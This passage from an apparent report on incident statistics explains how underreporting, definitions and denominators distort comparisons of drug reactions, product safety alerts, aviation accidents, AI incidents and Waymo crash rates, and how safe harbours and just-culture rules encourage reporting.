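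*Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dhakal, 2025), a master's thesis co-supervised at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, compares countries' reports with their level of human development, a measure that combines life expectancy, schooling and income and adjusts for inequality within each country. The table covers reports from 2010 to 2022 and again excludes COVID-19 vaccines.

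| Level of human development | Very high | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 18.3 million | 0.8 million | 3.4 million | 0.8 million |
| From consumers | 47% | 29% | 13% | 14% |
| From physicians | 29% | 51% | 38% | 48% |

The shares leave out reports that don't record who wrote them, which is a serious gap in the medium group, where they make up 72% of reports. Even so, the most developed countries probably send so many reports partly because their patients write them too. However, 82% of reports from the most developed countries scored low for completeness, compared with 44% from the least developed.

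Differences in human development accounted for 46% of the variation in countries' reports per person. People in richer countries also take more medicines and see doctors more often, so this figure doesn't measure underreporting. Dhakal cites a review that suggests harm is spread more evenly across countries than reports are. It found that drug reactions caused a median of 5.5% of hospital admissions in developing countries and 6.3% in developed ones. But the studies from developing countries varied widely, and people there may be less likely to reach a hospital.

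Reporting rates also differ greatly among poor countries. Eritrea sent 7.9% of the African Region's reports and Nigeria 11.5%, according to *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*. Nigeria has more than 220 million people and Eritrea about 3.5 million, so Eritrea sent dozens of times as many reports per person. Better monitoring is a far more likely explanation for a gap this large than more dangerous medicines, and the study counts some of the region's main contributors among the countries with more advanced monitoring.

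Reports on medicines for drug-resistant tuberculosis show a similar pattern. *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis* (Duga, Salvo and colleagues, 2023) analysed 7,474 reports in VigiBase from 2018 to 2020. India sent 5,048 of them, South Africa 446 and Eswatini 304. Eswatini has about a fiftieth of South Africa's population but sent two-thirds as many reports. Different rates of tuberculosis could explain some of this, but probably not most of it. The selection of reports may also have contributed, because the team left out reports without start dates for the treatment and the reaction. A country that kept careful records would lose fewer of its reports this way.

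### No alerts from Greece

Safety Gate alerts are spread very unevenly across EU member states, even though products move freely within the EU and dangerous ones should turn up in every country. *Record number of dangerous products intercepted by the EU in 2025* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) gives figures for the countries with the most and fewest alerts, and *Screening of dangerous products*, a notice from Hungary's consumer protection authority (NKFH), adds Hungary's. The rates per million use rounded population figures.

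| Country | Alerts in 2025 | Alerts per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1,193 | 20 |
| Germany | 465 | 6 |
| France | 455 | 7 |
| Hungary | 317 | 33 |
| Iceland | 5 | 13 |
| Romania | 2 | 0.1 |
| Greece | 0 | 0 |

Italy sent a quarter of all the alerts, most likely because its inspectors test a lot of cosmetics. The trade publication CosmeticOBS reports that cosmetics made up 94% of Italy's alerts in 2024. If the share was similar in 2025, Italy sent only about 70 alerts on everything else. Hungary, with a sixth of the population, sent about 155 alerts that didn't concern cosmetics containing the banned fragrance BMHCA. A ranking of countries by number of alerts would therefore depend heavily on whether it included cosmetics.

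This focus on cosmetics also explains much of the growth in alerts across Europe. Cosmetics rose from 10% of alerts in 2022 to 32% in 2023, which the European Commission attributed to more checks for banned chemicals, according to Agence Europe's *Cosmetics topped list of safety alerts issued by Member States in 2023*. Total alerts rose from 2,117 to 3,412 over the same period, according to the European Commission's *The Safety Gate Rapid Alert System in 2024* (2025). Cosmetics alerts thus rose from about 210 to about 1,090, which accounts for two-thirds of the total increase. The EU had banned the fragrance only in March 2022, so many of these products had been legal shortly before.

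Busy inspectors can also make their own country's manufacturers look bad. Italy was the country of origin for 614 of the products in the 2025 alerts, more than any other European country and over twice as many as Germany. Italian factories may be less careful, but Italian inspectors probably also come across more Italian products than inspectors elsewhere do.

The countries at the bottom are harder to explain. Greek shops almost certainly sold some dangerous products in 2025. Greek authorities may have done few checks, or found dangerous products and not notified them. They may also have found mainly products that another country had already notified. They would then have sent follow-up notifications, which don't count as alerts, so a country's number of alerts depends partly on how often it is the first to notify a product.

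The most defensible reading of the record total comes from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which says the figures cannot show whether products have become less safe or controls have become stricter. Iraola Iribarren takes the total to mean that creams, toys and chargers coming to Europe "have never been more dangerous", while the European Commission takes it as evidence of a more effective system. Hungary's authority is pleased to be in sixth place, ahead of Poland and Austria.

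### Aviation loses reports at the last step

Few airliner accidents go unnoticed, and national authorities normally investigate them. Reports are more likely to go missing afterwards, because many states don't fully meet their duty to send them to ICAO.

ICAO's expert panel can use other sources to fill many of the gaps in accident data, but this works much less well for near misses. If two aircraft pass too close over the sea and nobody is hurt, there may be no news story and no damage for a manufacturer to examine. A state that doesn't forward such cases will seem to have fewer of them.

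The panel's work could also help measure how many accidents go unreported. Suppose the panel learned of 40 accidents from manufacturers alone, and states had reported 30 of them. By the same reasoning as for the hospital and the regulator, the states' reports would cover about 75% of accidents. Repeating the calculation for each region would show where reports go missing, though a region with few accidents would need several years of data.

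### What the press notices about AI

Public databases of AI incidents depend mainly on journalists. An incident usually enters a database only if someone realises that an AI system was involved, a journalist writes about it, and the database's editors or software find the story. A country's incidents can go missing from the data at each of these steps.

An incident is more likely to be reported when the harm is visible. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, witnesses know at once that something went wrong, but if a program that screens tenants wrongly rejects 5,000 people, each of them sees one refusal and may never learn that software made the decision. Incidents involving well-known products are also more likely to be reported, because a mistake by ChatGPT makes a better story than the same mistake by an unknown company's chatbot. Language probably matters as well, since editors who read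 mostly English are more likely to find a failure in Chicago than one that only a local radio station in Senegal covered in Wolof.

Measuring how much press coverage skews an incident database requires a second source that doesn't depend on the press. Counting the database's entries by country isn't enough. If 60% of entries came from the United States, the reason could be that Americans use AI more, that it harms them more often, or that their press covers it more.

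Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and must also report how far their cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for the period from January 2019 to February 2025.

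The database recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Allowing for late press reports raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

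Abraham and colleagues then sorted each month into one of six phases, modelled on those that health agencies use for epidemics. The phases run from no known incidents, through rapid growth, to incidents that are rare and under control. The phases assigned from the two sources matched in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.06, or almost no agreement beyond chance.

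Press selection is probably not the only reason for the mismatch. The database's list included some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas with a human driver in charge, which the DMV's list of test vehicles would leave out. The paper's dates also contain an error, since it describes the period as 85 months when it lasts only 74. But neither problem is likely to explain such a weak relationship.

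### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Health agencies have long worked with incomplete counts, because many sick people never see a doctor. Abraham and colleagues borrowed three of their corrections.

1. Correct for delay. The self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the record, so recent months always look too quiet. If a database normally receives 40% of a month's incidents within the first month and has received ten so far, the eventual total will probably be about 25.
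2. Correct for exposure. For self-driving cars, this means dividing incidents by the miles driven.
3. Correct for attention. The team used Google searches as a measure of public interest, to separate a real rise in incidents from a burst of news coverage.

They also tried this on 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025. The raw count surged in 2023, but after the corrections the rise began in March 2022. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so the team estimated exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This is a crude measure, since someone can bookmark a program without using it, or use it many times. The correction for attention could also remove part of the real increase, because a serious wave of fraud would itself make people search for "deepfake".

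None of these corrections can recover an incident that no journalist wrote about. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the statistics alone are inadequate, and that panels of experts should interpret them using what they know about where each technology is used. As a demonstration, they read the database's reports on self-driving cars and identified when Waymo and Cruise had expanded in California and when Cruise had stopped. The approach is sensible, but the demonstration is a weak test of it because the same team had already analysed the DMV's figures.

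Capture-recapture would underestimate the number of missing AI incidents if analysts applied it to the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, just as it did when the regulator copied from the hospitals. Both lists rely on the news, so they would share many famous incidents and both miss the obscure ones. It would be better to compare a press-based list with one from a different source, such as complaints to consumer authorities or a sample of developers' own logs. Even then, analysts would have to work out which entries describe the same failure.

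### When more reports are good news

Suppose country B trained its doctors and improved its forms, so that a harm there became as likely to be recognised, reported and passed on as in country A. If it also made the product safer and halved the rate of harm, its reports would still rise from 48 to 150. A newspaper could truthfully write that reports had tripled, and most readers would wrongly conclude that the product had become more dangerous.

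In Ghana, reports of drug reactions rose from 13 per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018, according to *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023). Ghanaians may have taken more medicines by 2018, but it is hard to believe that medicines did ten times as much harm. Better reporting is a much more likely explanation for most of the rise.

Sometimes a product's use and the attention paid to its side effects increase at the same time. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that COVID-19 vaccines appear in 13.9% of all VigiBase reports, although large-scale vaccination began only around the end of 2020. Billions of people were vaccinated within a short time, while patients and doctors watched closely for side effects. The number of reports doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the surge.

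AI incident reports are likely to surge in a similar way. New York's reporting duty starts in January 2027, and the EU's duty for high-risk systems will probably take effect in December 2027. Both will produce reports of events that companies previously kept to themselves. Abraham and colleagues warn that, without information on how widely people use AI, a rise in reports will make AI look more hazardous when it has only become more common.

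Regulators could audit a random sample of developers' logs every year to check whether a rise in reports comes from more events or more complete reporting. Suppose the first audit finds 100 reportable events, of which developers had reported 20. A year later, an audit of the same size again finds 100, of which developers had reported 40. The official count would probably have doubled, even though the number of events had not changed.

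## Which comparisons survive incomplete reporting

Analysts can rarely find out how many incidents go unreported, so they look for comparisons that missing reports distort least. In medicine, they compare reports only with other reports, and under the right conditions the effects of underreporting cancel out. In aviation, they divide accidents by flights, which works because few airliner accidents go unnoticed.

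### Comparing reports with reports

In the medical method, called disproportionality, analysts check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about all the others. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 reports about a new antibiotic and 10,000 about other medicines.

| | Fainting | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
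| All other medicines | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Fainting appears in 3% of reports about the antibiotic and 1% of all other reports. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, which is 3.

The ratio also depends on reports of the antibiotic's other side effects, so a ratio of 3 doesn't mean that the antibiotic triples the risk of fainting. If the manufacturer changed a coating that upset people's stomachs, the 970 other reports might fall to 470. Fainting would then make up 6% of the antibiotic's reports and the ratio would double to 6, even though patients fainted no more often than before. A high ratio is still a reason to read the individual reports.

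### When underreporting cancels out

The table shows what happens to the ratio when people's reporting habits change but the true number of reactions stays the same.

| Change in reporting | Antibiotic: fainting / all | Others: fainting / all | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 / 1,000 | 100 / 10,000 | 3.0 |
| Half of all reports go missing | 15 / 500 | 50 / 5,000 | 3.0 |
| Half of the antibiotic's reports go missing | 15 / 500 | 100 / 10,000 | 3.0 |
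| Doctors report fainting twice as often, whatever the medicine | 60 / 1,030 | 200 / 10,100 | 2.9 |
| Publicity doubles reports of fainting with the antibiotic only | 60 / 1,030 | 100 / 10,000 | 5.8 |

Underreporting cancels out if the chance of a report depends separately on the medicine and on the event, but not on the combination of the two. The ratio changes little if doctors report fewer reactions to an old medicine or leave out mild reactions. The small drop to 2.9 in the fourth row comes from the formula. The reporting odds ratio, a similar measure, divides 30/970 by 100/9,900 and stays at 3.06 in each of the first four rows.

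Publicity and lawsuits break the condition because each affects one combination. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that tumours of the digestive system rose by 4.9 percentage points after 2015 as a share of events in lawyers' reports to VigiBase. They suggest that litigation over a class of heartburn medicines may be the reason. Medication errors in VigiBase also rose, from 1.3% to 5.0% of events in the Americas and from 0.4% to 1.8% in Europe, probably because regulators and coders were paying more attention to them. If that attention extended to all medicines equally, though, it would have had little effect on the ratios.

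Even when missing reports don't change the ratio, they weaken the evidence for it. With all the reports in the example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 4.5. With half of them it runs from 1.7 to 5.3, and with a tenth of them from 0.8 to 10.7. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a pair of medicine and event as a statistical signal only if it has at least five reports and the interval lies entirely above 1. With a tenth of the reports, the antibiotic would have only three reports of fainting and an interval that extends below 1, so the pair would not count as a signal. A country with severe underreporting will therefore miss real problems, even if its ratios are right on average.

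### Small numbers, mixed countries and one dominant product

Rare events can produce enormous ratios by accident. If analysts expect 0.01 reports of a reaction and receive one, the ratio is 100. The measure that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre supports for VigiBase, the information component, deals with this by shrinking ratios that rest on little evidence:

1. Calculate the expected number of reports. If 2% of all reports in the database mention a reaction, a medicine with 500 reports should have about ten that mention it.
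2. Add 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number.
3. Divide the first by the second and take the logarithm in base 2, so that zero means "as expected" and each further point doubles the ratio.

| Observed | Expected | Simple ratio | Ratio after adding 0.5 | Information component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 67 | 6.1 |

The method is Bayesian. Analysts start by assuming that the medicine and the event are unrelated, then revise their estimate using the reports. A hundred reports are enough to outweigh the starting assumption, which one report barely changes. Analysts usually declare a signal when the lower end of the 95% interval is above zero, which never happens with only one report.

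Two regulators with identical reports could still disagree about how many signals those reports contain, depending on the method and the comparison medicines they choose. Jeong and colleagues compared the injectable painkiller propacetamol with a range of other injectable medicines for fever and pain, testing five reactions in European reports. The information component gave four signals, while the reporting odds ratio gave only two, because they required a ratio above 2. When they compared propacetamol with injectable paracetamol alone, two of the four signals disappeared.

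Pooling reports from different countries can create a signal that doesn't appear in any single country's reports. In this invented example, people in country A report headaches far more readily than people in country B.

| | Headaches with medicine X | Headaches with other medicines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 180 of 900 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Country B | 5 of 100 (5%) | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 1.0 |
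| Both together | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) | 650 of 10,000 (6.5%) | 2.8 |

Medicine X looks suspicious in the pooled data only because most of its reports come from country A. To correct for this, analysts stratify the data: they calculate the expected number of reports in each country separately, which gives 180 and 5, and add the results. The total of 185 equals the number observed, so the signal disappears. However, dividing reports by country, and perhaps also by age and year, can leave some groups almost empty. Stratification also can't correct for publicity within a country.

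One heavily reported product can also hide another product's signal, an effect called masking. Suppose a mass vaccination campaign adds 5,000 reports to the pool in the antibiotic example, and 500 of them mention fainting. Fainting now makes up 4% of reports on products other than the antibiotic, so the antibiotic's ratio falls from 3 to 0.75. Analysts can deal with this by removing the dominant product's reports and recalculating the ratio. Panajotovikj and Mestres left out every report that mentioned a COVID-19 vaccine when they looked for signals.

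### Four databases, two million signals

Panajotovikj and Mestres examined VigiBase, Japan's JADER, America's FAERS, and VAERS, the American database for vaccines. They removed duplicates by matching the contents of reports, then calculated the proportional reporting ratio for every pair of medicine and event in each database.

| | VigiBase | FAERS | VAERS | JADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from consumers | 41% | 53% | Not comparable | 7% |
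| Reports from physicians | 40% | 25% | Not comparable | 71% |
| Pairs of medicine and event | 7.5 million | 7.7 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Pairs with a signal | 1.2 million | 1.6 million | 107,000 | 96,000 |
| Share of pairs with a signal | 16.1% | 21.1% | 11.0% | 9.8% |

A medicine-event pair was about twice as likely to produce a signal in FAERS as in JADER. JADER has about as many pairs as reports, so many pairs never reach the minimum of five reports. The difference therefore doesn't mean that American patients suffer twice as many kinds of side effect. VigiBase has more reports than FAERS, but its pairs were less likely to produce a signal. Panajotovikj and Mestres suspect that mixing many countries' reporting habits weakens the associations.

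The databases also agree less than their size might suggest. Of the two million different signals, 55% appeared in only one database. Just 0.1% appeared in all four, partly because VAERS covers little except vaccines. The best agreement was between VigiBase and FAERS, which shared 789,000 signals, about two-thirds of VigiBase's total. But VigiBase also contained 55% of the reports in FAERS, so a signal that appears in both may come from the same patients. An analyst who wants independent confirmation has to remove the shared reports first.

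JADER looks more independent, since 92% of its reports had no match elsewhere. That figure may be too high, because Japan also sends reports to VigiBase and the matching could have missed some whose details changed on the way. Panajotovikj and Mestres acknowledge that their method can miss real overlap, and they did not test how much their results depend on the matching rules.

Panajotovikj and Mestres warn against reading such differences as differences between patients, and the data on deaths illustrate why. Whether deaths appear more common in VAERS, which covers American vaccines, or JADER, which covers Japanese medicines, depends on which reports are counted. Among reports that record a medical outcome, 22.4% of those in VAERS mention a death, compared with 8.6% in JADER. But only 8% of VAERS reports record an outcome, compared with 72% in JADER, so recorded deaths make up about 1.8%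 of all VAERS reports and 6.2% of all JADER reports. None of these percentages measures the risk of dying, because people report deaths much more readily than rashes.

### Why aviation has two accident rates

ICAO's 2025 accident rate was higher than IATA's (2.2 against 1.32 per million flights), mainly because the two organisations define an accident differently.

Suppose turbulence throws a passenger against the ceiling and breaks her arm but doesn't damage the aircraft. ICAO counts this as an accident because a broken arm is a serious injury, but IATA doesn't, because it generally requires a death or major structural damage. IATA counts damage as major only if the aircraft is a total loss or the repair costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. IATA notes that ICAO's definition ignores cost and so includes many events with minimal financial consequences.

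Turbulence alone can account for a gap of this size. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024) lists 66 accidents for 2023, and turbulence was the main category for 24 of them. Removing those leaves 42, the same number IATA now gives for that year. The two lists can't be identical, though, because IATA includes charter flights and ICAO's figure covers only scheduled ones. This difference probably also explains why IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025 and ICAO only four, even though IATA counted far fewer accidents overall.

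Regional figures differ for another reason. If a Canadian airline has an accident in Europe, ICAO assigns it to Europe, where it happened, and IATA assigns it to North America, where the airline is based.

In 2010, ICAO and IATA signed an agreement with the European Commission and the US Department of Transportation to exchange safety information, and from 2011 the two organisations developed a common accident rate. According to *Harmonised Accident-Rate Reporting*, the rate uses ICAO's definition of an accident but covers both scheduled and unscheduled commercial flights on aircraft over 5,700 kg, and it includes turbulence injuries. Werfelman (2013) reports that ICAO and IATA then published their annual reports simultaneously for the first time, with a shared rate of 2.4 accidents per million flights for 2012, down from 3.6 in 2011.

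For 2013 they also agreed on common flight phases and accident categories. Jackman (2014) explains in *Analysis of Newly Harmonized Data Confirms Global Priorities* that the common criteria gave 103 accidents that year, while ICAO's traditional count of scheduled flights gave 90. ICAO published both figures, which was a sensible compromise because each organisation could keep its own long series and readers still had one figure with a common definition. But the separate figures for 2025 show that harmonisation didn't replace the older measures, so anyone comparing rates still has to check which measure each rate uses.

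Even one organisation's figures may not be comparable between its reports. IATA (2024) gave 30 accidents for 2023, but IATA (2025) gave 42 for the same year. IATA attributed the changes in its data to a revised definition of an accident and better information on accidents and flights. TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives the latest figures, including another revision for 2024.

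| Year of the accidents | As first published | As revised |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 accidents, 0.80 per million flights | 42 accidents, 1.09 per million |
| 2024 | 46 accidents, 1.13 per million | 54 accidents, 1.42 per million |
| 2025 | 51 accidents, 1.32 per million | No revision yet |

IATA's revised figures show that the rate fell from 1.42 in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025. Someone who collected the headline figure each spring would see a rise from 1.13 to 1.32 and think that flying had become more dangerous. When a definition changes, the figures stay comparable only if the publisher recalculates the earlier years, as IATA did, and readers take the whole series from the same edition.

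Chance affects regions with few flights even more than Europe. In 2023, ICAO's Western and Central African region had one accident in about 264,000 departures, a rate of 3.78 per million. A second accident would have doubled the rate, and with no accidents the region would have tied with the Middle East for the lowest rate in the world.

Deaths can also rise while the accident rate falls. ICAO recorded fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024 (85, down from 95) and fewer fatal ones (4, down from 10), but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. To compare how survivable accidents are, IATA adds up the share of people on board who died in each one. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1 and one that kills half counts as 0.5, whatever the size of the aircraft.

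### What to divide AI incidents by

Analysts can divide aviation incidents by the number of flights, but AI has no single equivalent. They could divide AI incidents by the number of users, conversations, agent hours or deployments (separate products or organisations that use a model). The choice can change which of two developers looks safer, even if both have the same number of incidents in a month.

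| Denominator | Developer A | Developer B | Who looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 million, so 3 incidents per million | 5 million, so 12 per million | B, by a factor of four |
| Conversations | 100 million, so 0.6 per million | 200 million, so 0.3 per million | A, by a factor of two |
| Agent hours | 6 million, so 10 per million | 2 million, so 30 per million | B, by a factor of three |
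| Deployments | 300, so 20 per 100 | 1,200, so 5 per 100 | A, by a factor of four |

The best denominator for an incident rate depends on the kind of harm. The number of users suits harm that builds up in one person over time, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The number of conversations suits mistakes that can happen whenever someone asks a question, such as a wrong medicine dose. Neither is much use for an agent that works alone all night after one instruction. Agent hours work better there, with ten copies running for an hour counting as ten hours. But a faster model does more in each hour, so its hourly incident rate could rise even if each action were as safe as before. Dividing by the number of actions would avoid this, if companies agreed on what counts as one action.

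Deployments are the weakest of the four, because a hospital network and a student's weekend project each count as one. They are still useful for comparing faults in how organisations set up a model, such as giving it access to files it doesn't need.

The numerator and the denominator also have to cover the same use. If a developer's incident count includes other companies' apps but its conversation count covers only its own chatbot, the rate will be too high.

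No one organisation has all of these numbers. A developer that runs its own model can count conversations on its servers, but it may not know how many people use an app that another company built on the model. The app's maker knows that, and a business that runs agents knows how long they worked. For models that people download, the number of downloads is a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve a million people and another may never run.

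Incident rates by country are even harder to estimate. An app for Kenyan farmers may send all its questions through a server in Ireland, so the AI developer would see Irish traffic. Unless the app's maker supplied the users' locations, the harm would be counted in Kenya and the usage in Ireland, making AI look too dangerous in Kenya and too safe in Ireland.

Disproportionality can at least help find problems when nobody knows how many people used each model. If 12 of 200 reports about one model concern self-harm, compared with 40 of 2,000 about all other models, self-harm's share of reports is three times as high for that model. The same weaknesses would apply, probably more strongly. A news story about one chatbot and one kind of harm would prompt reports of that combination. And if one popular chatbot accounted for most of the reports, its problems could mask the same problems in other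 chatbots.

### How a new threshold broke a crash series

Driverless cars are one of the few AI systems with an obvious unit of exposure, the mile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report driverless car crashes since 2021. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, if the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag opened, or if a vehicle needed towing. The rules apply only if the driving system was on at the time of the crash or within the 30 seconds before it.

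Until June 2025, companies also had to report every other crash that did any damage at all. Since 16 June 2025, they have had to report a minor crash only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- the damage is likely to exceed $1,000;
- no other vehicle was involved;
- the driverless car hit another vehicle or an object, instead of being hit.

Suppose a driverless car is waiting at a red light when another driver bumps into it and does $600 of damage. The company would have had to report this crash in May 2025 but not in July. If the driverless car had bumped into the car in front, the company would have had to report it in both months.

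NHTSA wanted to spend less time on minor bumps, which rarely help it find defects. The change makes sense for that purpose, because a car hit while standing still probably didn't cause the crash. NHTSA calls the system "an early-warning mechanism" and says it isn't currently designed for normalised comparisons. It also declined to require reports of near misses, because doing so would add to companies' work.

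Crash counts from before and after the amendment, however, are not directly comparable. A company's total could fall in the summer of 2025 without any change in how its cars drove. The amendment also ended most duplicate reporting, where a manufacturer and an operator each reported the same crash, which further reduced the number of reports. NHTSA now keeps the data from the two periods in separate files.

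Incomplete reporting could have a large effect on counts of minor crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, found that in 45% of its reported crashes the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it stopped comparing its rate for all crashes with that of human drivers. Its data leave out some minor crashes depending on who hit whom, and no data on human drivers do the same, so the comparison would have favoured Waymo. The company expected its figures on injuries and airbags to be unaffected, since those crashes must still be reported. That is clearly true of airbags, but there may be a small gap for slight injuries. According to NHTSA's summary of the rules, a company might not have to report a sore neck that needed no hospital visit if another car had hit the taxi and done little damage.

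### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

NHTSA's rules require crash reports but not mileage, so calculating crash rates requires mileage figures from the companies. Waymo reports that its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It calculates that average human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries and 357 more in which an airbag opened over the same distance in the same cities, so its cars had 95% and 82% fewer of these crashes, respectively.

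The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched these rates to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Without this matching, the study would compare taxis on city streets with people driving on empty rural roads. Waymo later also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

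Waymo also tries to measure its crashes and those of human drivers in the same way. For serious injuries, it requests the police report on each of its crashes and uses the severity recorded there, because the figures for human drivers also come from the police.

People don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own to NHTSA. According to the trade newsletter EVwire, Waymo corrects the human injury figures for unreported crashes, so the result depends partly on modelling.

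| Assumed share of human injury crashes that police record | Estimated human crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no correction) | 70 | 71% |
| 90% | 78 | 74% |
| 70% | 100 | 80% |

The correction favours Waymo, but omitting it would be unfair to the company. In this example, the conclusion holds with or without the correction, although the exact percentage changes. The comparison is much more uncertain for crashes that only damage property. Waymo considers it the least trustworthy of all its comparisons, and notes that such crashes are systematically missing from Californian police data.

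Crashes that set off airbags or seriously injure someone are the better basis for comparison, because they are much harder to keep from the police. But they are rare. A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies that Waymo had only about three. Even if the human figure were exact, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere between roughly 85% and 99%, though even 85% would be a very large difference.

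Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The data call for caution partly because the company chooses the measures and does the calculations itself. Crash data also leave out some problems, such as a taxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. None of these points makes it likely that Waymo's cars seriously injure people as often as human drivers do, but they limit what the percentages cover.

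Anyone can download Waymo's crash data and check the calculations. Insurance claims provide a more independent check, because an injured person has a financial reason to file one whether or not the police came. EVwire reports that a separate study by the insurer Swiss Re found similar reductions in liability claims.

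## What makes companies and professionals report

A company that discovers its own failure often has a financial reason to keep quiet, unlike an injured person with an insurance claim. This reason is stronger in some countries than in others, depending on their laws, courts and press, which affects how comparable their reports are.

### The reporter's choice

Suppose a company discovers a failure in its product that nobody outside the company knows about. Reporting it would cost 2 million in legal fees, staff time and lost customers. If the company hides the failure, there is a one in ten chance that the authorities will find out and it will pay a penalty of 10 million. Hiding the failure therefore costs 1 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will hide it.

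A safe harbour is a legal promise that the authorities will not use a timely, candid report against the reporter, or will reduce the penalty. If it cuts the cost of reporting to 0.5 million, reporting becomes cheaper than not reporting. A larger penalty for not reporting, or a higher chance of discovery, could have the same effect.

| Rules | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
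|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 million | 1 million | Hide |
| With a safe harbour | 0.5 million | 1 million | Report |
| Penalty of 25 million | 2 million | 2.5 million | Report |
| One-in-four chance of discovery | 2 million | 2.5 million | Report |

Suppose two countries have the same law and the same failures, but journalists and whistleblowers expose a quarter of hidden failures in one and a tenth in the other. Companies will report failures in the first country and hide them in the second, so the country with closer scrutiny will look more dangerous.

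A safe harbour has no effect on a company that never looks for failures, because the company has nothing to report. Suppose a review of the company's records costs 0.1 million and has a 50% chance of finding one reportable failure. The law may punish companies only for hiding failures they know about, or also for missing failures they should have found. The table assumes the same penalty and chance of discovery under both rules.

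| Rules | Average cost of not looking | Average cost of looking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a safe harbour nor a duty to look | 0 | 0.6 million | Don't look |
| Safe harbour only | 0 | 0.35 million | Don't look |
| Duty to look only | 0.5 million | 0.6 million | Don't look |
| Both | 0.5 million | 0.35 million | Look and report |

If the company only had a duty to look for faults, it would hide whatever it found, so the review would cost money and save nothing. With both rules, it pays 0.1 million for the review and has a 50% chance of paying another 0.5 million for a report. Real companies also look for faults because they want better products, and many managers care about safety for its own sake. These motives make reporting more common than the model predicts, but they differ between companies.

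### Aviation's promises to pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975. A year later it handed the reports to NASA, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

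NASA still runs this programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who breaks a rule can send NASA a report within ten days. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot lacks the skill to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

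NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its database. However, it passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1976, which suggests that pilots trust it. The system has always offered some form of immunity from penalties, so the total doesn't show how many reports the immunity causes. Immunity also affects which events pilots report. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude gains more from filing than one who noticed a badly placed runway sign. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens.

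Denmark offers better evidence because its rules changed. Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes used to risk prosecution, and newspapers could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. In 2001, parliament made reporting mandatory and confidential, and promised not to punish people who reported within 72 hours. The promise did not cover accidents, sabotage or gross negligence. Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the reform and more than 900 in the year after, according to *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control* by Nørbjerg, who worked for the Danish air traffic control company Naviair.

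The reform almost certainly caused most of the increase, because Danish airspace cannot have become 60 times more dangerous in a year. But the reform changed several things at once, and no similar group of controllers stayed under the old rules for comparison. The figures can't show whether immunity, confidentiality or the new duty mattered most.

### Just culture in European law

The EU applied a similar approach to all its members through Regulation 376/2014, which has covered airlines, airports and air traffic control since November 2015. Pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff must report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and their employers then have 72 hours to inform the authorities. The regulation is based on just culture, the rule that people are not punished for honest mistakes they report, but gross negligence and wilful violations are still punished.

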